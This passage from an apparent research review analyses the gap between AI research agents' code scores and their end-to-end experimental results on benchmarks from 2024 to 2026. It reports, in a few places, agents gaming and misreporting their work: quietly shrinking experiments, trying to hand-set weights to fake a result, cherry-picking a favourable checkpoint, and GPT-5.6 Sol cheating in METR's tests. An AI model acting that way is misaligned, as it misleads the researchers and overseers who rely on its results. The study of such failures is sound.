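*Beyond Execution* (2026) gives the best evidence for this explanation. Of 30 attempts to reproduce experiments, 53.3% were incomplete, and in 20.0% the agent quietly weakened the experiment, for example by training for fewer steps. The paper attributes both problems to fixed compute limits, which it says made agents choose between stopping early and running a smaller experiment. These results don't show how many experiments would have succeeded with more compute.

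Other agents failed with plenty of time left. On ResearchFlow-Eval, eight of the nine systems finished their first run within seven hours, although they had 72 hours and instructions to keep working on unmet claims. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also had budget left, and poor judgment held them back. Faster hardware didn't improve Codex's papers on ResearchArena either.

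Extra time also helps little if an agent spends it on the wrong problem. In one run that Fei and colleagues describe, an agent had to infer physical quantities in six problems, and its score was the average of the six. One problem, about fluid flow, scored −12.1 and pulled the average below zero. The agent recognized this and made one failed attempt to fix it. It then worked on a problem where it was already ahead and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79, which increased the average by only 0.07.

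### How the answer depends on what the agent receives

The next table gives the main weakness on each test. The tests use different models and scoring rules, so the sizes of the losses can't be compared between tests.

| Test | What the agent receives | Where it loses most |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchEnvBench | A GPU-heavy repository and no machine-learning software | Getting the program to run on a GPU |
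| ReplicatorBench, by Nguyen and colleagues | A social-science claim, with the data left to find online | Finding the data |
| PaperBench | A machine-learning paper without its code | Getting from written code to completed experiments |
| EXP-Bench, by Kon and colleagues | A question, an outline of the method and part of the code | No single stage, since the answer depends on the order of the checks |
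| PRBench, by Qiu and colleagues | A physics paper and instructions | Getting from complete-looking code to correct numbers |
| *PAPERBENCHX* | A paper, a task description and installed scientific software | Showing that the output supports the claim |
| ARE-bench, by Lin and colleagues | A request and the files of an unfinished project | Execution and design, or analysis after allowing for checklist length |
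| FIRE-Bench, by Wang and colleagues | A research question, data and a metric | Planning and conclusions |
| ResearchFlow-Eval, by Jiang and colleagues | A research brief and data | Producing evidence that meets each claim |

Agents that have to find data or install difficult software often fail at those steps. When that work is already done and a paper supplies the experimental design, more agents reach a result, and the main problem is that the result may be wrong. An agent given only a question can also run the wrong experiment.

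Comparisons within a single study support this better than the table does, because the models and graders stay the same. On FIRE-Bench, the main problem moved from planning to implementation and execution when the tasks needed more compute. Nguyen and colleagues' agents were good at running and debugging code but much weaker at finding the data the code needed.

The contrast is even sharper in *PaperDoctor*, where most checks on ICML papers failed after running, while most checks on AI-written papers (68 of 86) failed before anything ran, partly because of restricted data. Of the 18 checks on AI-written papers that did run, 13 matched the reported number. The overall success rates were still similar, at 11% for the ICML papers and 15% for the AI-written ones.

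If an agent replicating a machine-learning paper can get the software working, the most likely main cause of the gap is therefore code that runs but produces wrong results. For an agent that starts from a question, the stagewise runs suggest that much of what later looks like poor execution comes from the agent's own choice of claims and experiments.

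## Did the gap narrow between 2024 and 2026?

Agents completed many more whole research tasks in 2026 than in 2024, and the gap narrowed on Kaggle competitions and on running authors' code. End-to-end scores rose faster than subtask scores on those tasks, partly because the subtask scores were already close to 100%. Success rates also rose on harder work, such as carrying out a whole project, but the published scores don't show whether the gap narrowed there.

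### Why a higher score may not mean a smaller gap

METR estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time a person would need, for a model to complete it in half of its attempts. The estimate was 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The GPT-5 estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. The increase fits the general rise in end-to-end performance, but there is no subtask score to compare it with.

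An overall PaperBench score has a different problem, because it mixes code with execution and results. Suppose that code carries 57% of the weight, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores implied, and that an agent scores 42% on code and nothing on the rest. A later model could raise the overall score from 24% to 40% in very different ways:

| Model | Code | Execution and results | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
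| Earlier model | 42% | 0% | 24% | 42 points |
| Later model that only writes better code | 70% | 0% | 40% | 70 points |
| Later model that only gets more code to work | 42% | 37% | 40% | 5 points |

### PaperBench scores after the original paper

OpenAI continued to use PaperBench in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, o4-mini scored 24%, o1 scored 23% and o3 scored 18%. o1's score is close to the 24.4% that Starace and colleagues had measured.

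The same card shows a large gap between small and larger tasks. Both o3 and o4-mini got nearly perfect scores on 18 coding problems from OpenAI's job interviews, which are about an hour's work. When asked to replicate code changes made by OpenAI's staff, o3 succeeded 44% of the time and o4-mini 39%. o3 did better than o4-mini on those changes but worse on PaperBench.

The later cards used different settings:

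| System card | Papers | Reasoning effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 20 | High | o4-mini leads with 24% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 10 | High | GPT-5 is OpenAI's best model so far |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 10 | High | GPT-5.2 is one point behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | 10 | Extra High | GPT-5.2-Codex is OpenAI's best model so far |

The ten papers each need less than 10 gigabytes of external data, so they may be easier than the full set. Even a random choice of ten would typically have moved o1's average by two or three points, because its scores varied so much between papers.

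Some models also became able to continue a task beyond a single context window, which is the amount of text a model can consider at once. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this ability in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes a similar feature in GPT-5.2-Codex, which compresses earlier work to make room for more. This could help a lot on tasks that take many hours.

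The rankings suggest that OpenAI's models got better at PaperBench during 2025. But none of the four cards gives separate scores for code, execution and results, so they can't show whether the gap narrowed.

ReproAgent scored 73.7% for code alone, about twice Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 35.4%. Claude scored 0.7% for results. If ReproAgent's code score were similar on the full test, it would need to match more than 39% of the results to have a smaller gap than Claude in percentage points, but only about 1.5% to have a smaller ratio of code score to results score. The human participants matched 8.9%. With that results score, ReproAgent would have a wider gap in points than Claude but a much smaller ratio.

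### Three generations on the same project

ResearchFlow-Eval allows a more direct comparison, because Jiang and colleagues ran three OpenAI models on the same project in the same version of Codex. The scores to compare are module development, which covers the method's code, and result quality, which covers the evidence. Result quality gives partial credit, so it is not a strict end-to-end score.

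The scores in the first two score columns are averages over two runs, each graded by two judges. The gaps are in points, with the ratio of the two scores in parentheses.

| Model | Module development | Result quality | Gap, both judges | Gap, Claude Opus 5 judging | Gap, GPT-6 Astra judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.7 | 25.6 | 27 (2.1) | 21 (1.6) | 33 (2.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.2 | 46.2 | 19 (1.4) | −4 (0.9) | 42 (2.6) |
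| GPT-6 Astra | 75.0 | 51.2 | 24 (1.5) | 7 (1.1) | 41 (2.4) |

On average, both newer models have a smaller gap than GPT-5.5, but this result depends on Claude Opus 5's grades. When GPT-6 Astra is the judge, the gap grows by about eight points while the ratio falls slightly.

Most of the disagreement comes from the second runs of the two newer models, where Claude Opus 5 gave doubtful scores of 100 for result quality. If we replace those scores with the other judge's score of 30, the average gap grows from 27 points for GPT-5.5 to 36 for Sol and 41 for Astra. The ratio also rises slightly, from 2.1 for GPT-5.5 to 2.3 for Sol and 2.2 for Astra.

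That correction may go too far. Claude Opus 5 also gave the code in GPT-6 Astra's second run a higher score than the other judge did (96.4 against 71.4), and the correction leaves that score unchanged. In the first runs, where neither judge gave a perfect score, Claude Opus 5's scores still show a smaller gap for GPT-6 Astra (17 points) than for GPT-5.5 (24), but a larger one for Sol (28).

The number of claims met is closer to an end-to-end measure because each claim either meets its criterion or fails. Across the four evaluations, GPT-5.5 met 4 of 40 claims, Sol 9 and Astra 10. Both judges found the newer models met more claims. The next table compares these rates with the code scores.

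| Model | Module development | Claims met | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.7 | 10.0% | 43 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.2 | 22.5% | 43 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.0 | 25.0% | 50 | 3.0 |

By this measure, the newer models improved proportionally more on claims than on code, but the gap in points did not shrink. None of the three met all ten claims in any run, so all of them would score zero if the whole project had to succeed.

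Agents of different strengths show a similar pattern on *PAPERBENCHX*. The gap between modeling and validation scores is slightly larger for GPT-6 Astra than for the much weaker HY3 (20 points against 17), but the ratio between the two scores is smaller (1.4 against 1.9).

The three-generation comparison is weak evidence of a trend. It covers two runs per model on one project, and the 40 verdicts for each model come from two judges grading the same 20 outcomes. All three models are newer than GPT-5.2-Codex, so the comparison spans less than a year.

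Jiang and colleagues also gave the newer models a context window about three times as large as GPT-5.5's. In the first run, GPT-5.5 stopped after 18 minutes, while Astra worked for 66 minutes and Sol for 103. Some of the improvement may come from working longer rather than from better research skills.

On the second project, the difference between the two newer models was larger than any difference between generations on the first. Both scored 75 for module development, but Sol scored 100 for result quality and Astra scored zero, so the gap was −25 points for Sol and 75 for Astra. With so much variation, detecting a ten-point change would take many more projects.

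### The tests that replaced PaperBench

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 does not list PaperBench among its AI self-improvement tests, so OpenAI dropped it from that set after December 2025.

One test in the GPT-5.5 card uses 41 real bugs that came up in OpenAI's research experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4's. It was less reliable on bugs that would have taken a person longer to fix, even though for that comparison OpenAI counted any help that would have unblocked the researcher as a success.

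Debugging is only one part of research, but a bug that takes days to find can hold up everything else. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the newer models Sol and Terra did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 on this debugging test but still solved only some of the difficult bugs.

OpenAI replaced most of the other tests in the same card:

| Test | What the agent must do | How OpenAI scores it |
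|---|---|---|
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness and improvement in speed |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a target quality as fast as possible | Share of the original training time saved |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a base model as on PostTrainBench, but within five hours | Progress from the base model's score towards that of the developer's instruction-following version |
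| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 data-science problems, some from 2025 and 2026 | Percentile rank among strong AI-generated solutions |

GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better than GPT-5.5 on NanoGPT and also beat it on PostTrainBench Lite. The models often relied on a few strategies on PostTrainBench Lite, and at higher reasoning efforts they sometimes tuned a model so closely to the test that its performance fell.

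These tests measure whether a whole task succeeded, so they are useful evidence about end-to-end performance. But each gives the agent something definite to improve, so they resemble Kaggle competitions more than paper replication. They also have no separate score based on reading the code, so they can't replace PaperBench as a measure of the gap.

### Success on real research tasks at OpenAI

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), a study of how OpenAI's staff use agents, reports that agents are handling more complex tasks and succeeding more often. OpenAI also says it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

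A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looks at where agents' performance is still uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports three of the figures:

- Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help.
- They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs.
- They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

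Checking training runs and writing inference code are separate kinds of work, so the 54-point difference between them is not a gap between subtask and end-to-end scores. It does show that coding is not always the easy part. Agents often score well on code in research benchmarks, where a judge may only read it, but inference code has to run correctly and fast inside a large existing system.

These figures are valuable because they come from work that researchers needed done, but a success rate from a single period can't show a trend. The tasks may also have become harder, since researchers tend to give an agent more difficult work once it can handle easier jobs. The success rate could then stay flat even while the agents got much better.

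### A model trained to replicate papers

Faraday provides more direct evidence that training can affect the gap. Falck and colleagues built it by training Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, with reinforcement learning on 242 of the Replica benchmark's one-hour tasks, all from machine-learning papers. The model attempted each task several times, and training made it more likely to repeat what it had done in the attempts that the Replica judge scored highest.

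Faraday decides what to investigate and gives coding jobs to Codex running GPT-5.5, a far larger model. Falck and colleagues compared this combination with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and with GPT-5.5 in Codex working alone.

On 68 held-out tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, Faraday beat both Claude and Codex 60% of the time (chance would give about a third). Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's. On the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, it beat both 73% of the time.

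Training explains the improvement better than the scaffold does. The original Qwen model, run in the same scaffold with the same coding tool, scored lowest of all the agents. Falck and colleagues also had Claude rewrite the instructions for Codex 24 times, using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts, but Codex scored little better with the final version than with the original.

Faraday scored about the same as Claude on how faithfully it implemented the experiment, but higher on how deeply it tested the claim and how well it reproduced the claim. Its advantage therefore came mainly from the experiments and their results rather than from more faithful code.

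For example, one task required Faraday to train an early type of neural network to produce a regular on-off signal, but the first attempt failed. Faraday's coding agent then tried to set the network's weights by hand, which would have produced the right picture without testing whether the network could learn. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. When Codex worked alone, it steered the network towards the expected signal and then picked a favorable checkpoint.

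This is good evidence that training can improve an agent's research decisions, but weaker evidence about how often its results are correct. The judge gives partial credit, and Faraday was trained on that judge's scores. Falck and colleagues did not test whether people prefer Faraday on average.

The hour-long limit also makes the tasks much smaller than most whole papers. Falck and colleagues tried eight larger tasks with much more computing power. Faraday beat Claude on five of them, but eight tasks are too few to settle whether its advantage holds on larger tasks.

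### Other reasons the gap could change

Newer models may have memorized the papers in a benchmark. OpenAI reported PaperBench results only for runs without web browsing because information about the papers is available online, but blocking the web doesn't remove what a model learned in training. An agent that has memorized a whole repository could get every part of an experiment right. This might raise its end-to-end score more than its code score, narrowing the gap without making the agent better at unfamiliar research.

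Falck and colleagues found that every agent did worse on more recent papers. They suggest this is because the training data contain less about those papers and because newer experiments need more computing power. ResearchFlow-Eval has a similar weakness, since a model may have seen the source paper in training despite the cutoff date for literature searches.

A gap can also narrow because a subtask has become too easy. Once every Kaggle entry is valid, the gap between valid entries and medals is the share of entries that don't win a medal, and every extra medal reduces it. This doesn't show that agents are improving faster at winning medals than at producing valid entries, because the score for valid entries is already at its maximum and can't show further improvement.

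Better scaffolds can widen or narrow the gap. More working time might help an agent finish its experiments, but on PaperBench, removing o1's option to stop early raised its code score without improving its results. When a comparison changes both the model and the scaffold, we can't tell which one changed the gap.

Replacing benchmarks with harder ones can hide progress. OpenAI retired one coding test partly because models were scoring close to the maximum, and it replaced the less informative Kaggle problems with new ones. If researchers keep replacing tests that agents pass, the latest tests will always show a large shortfall.

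A faulty test can do the same. OpenAI-Proof Q&A asks models to find the causes of 20 problems that had each delayed an OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5 led with 2% in August 2025, and the best score in the GPT-5.2 system card that December was 8%. These scores seemed to show that agents almost never solved such problems. OpenAI later dropped the test after finding that some problems could not be solved under its conditions.

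Cheating can instead exaggerate progress. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often by exploiting bugs or using forbidden strategies. The estimate of how long a task Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts, so METR did not consider it reliable.
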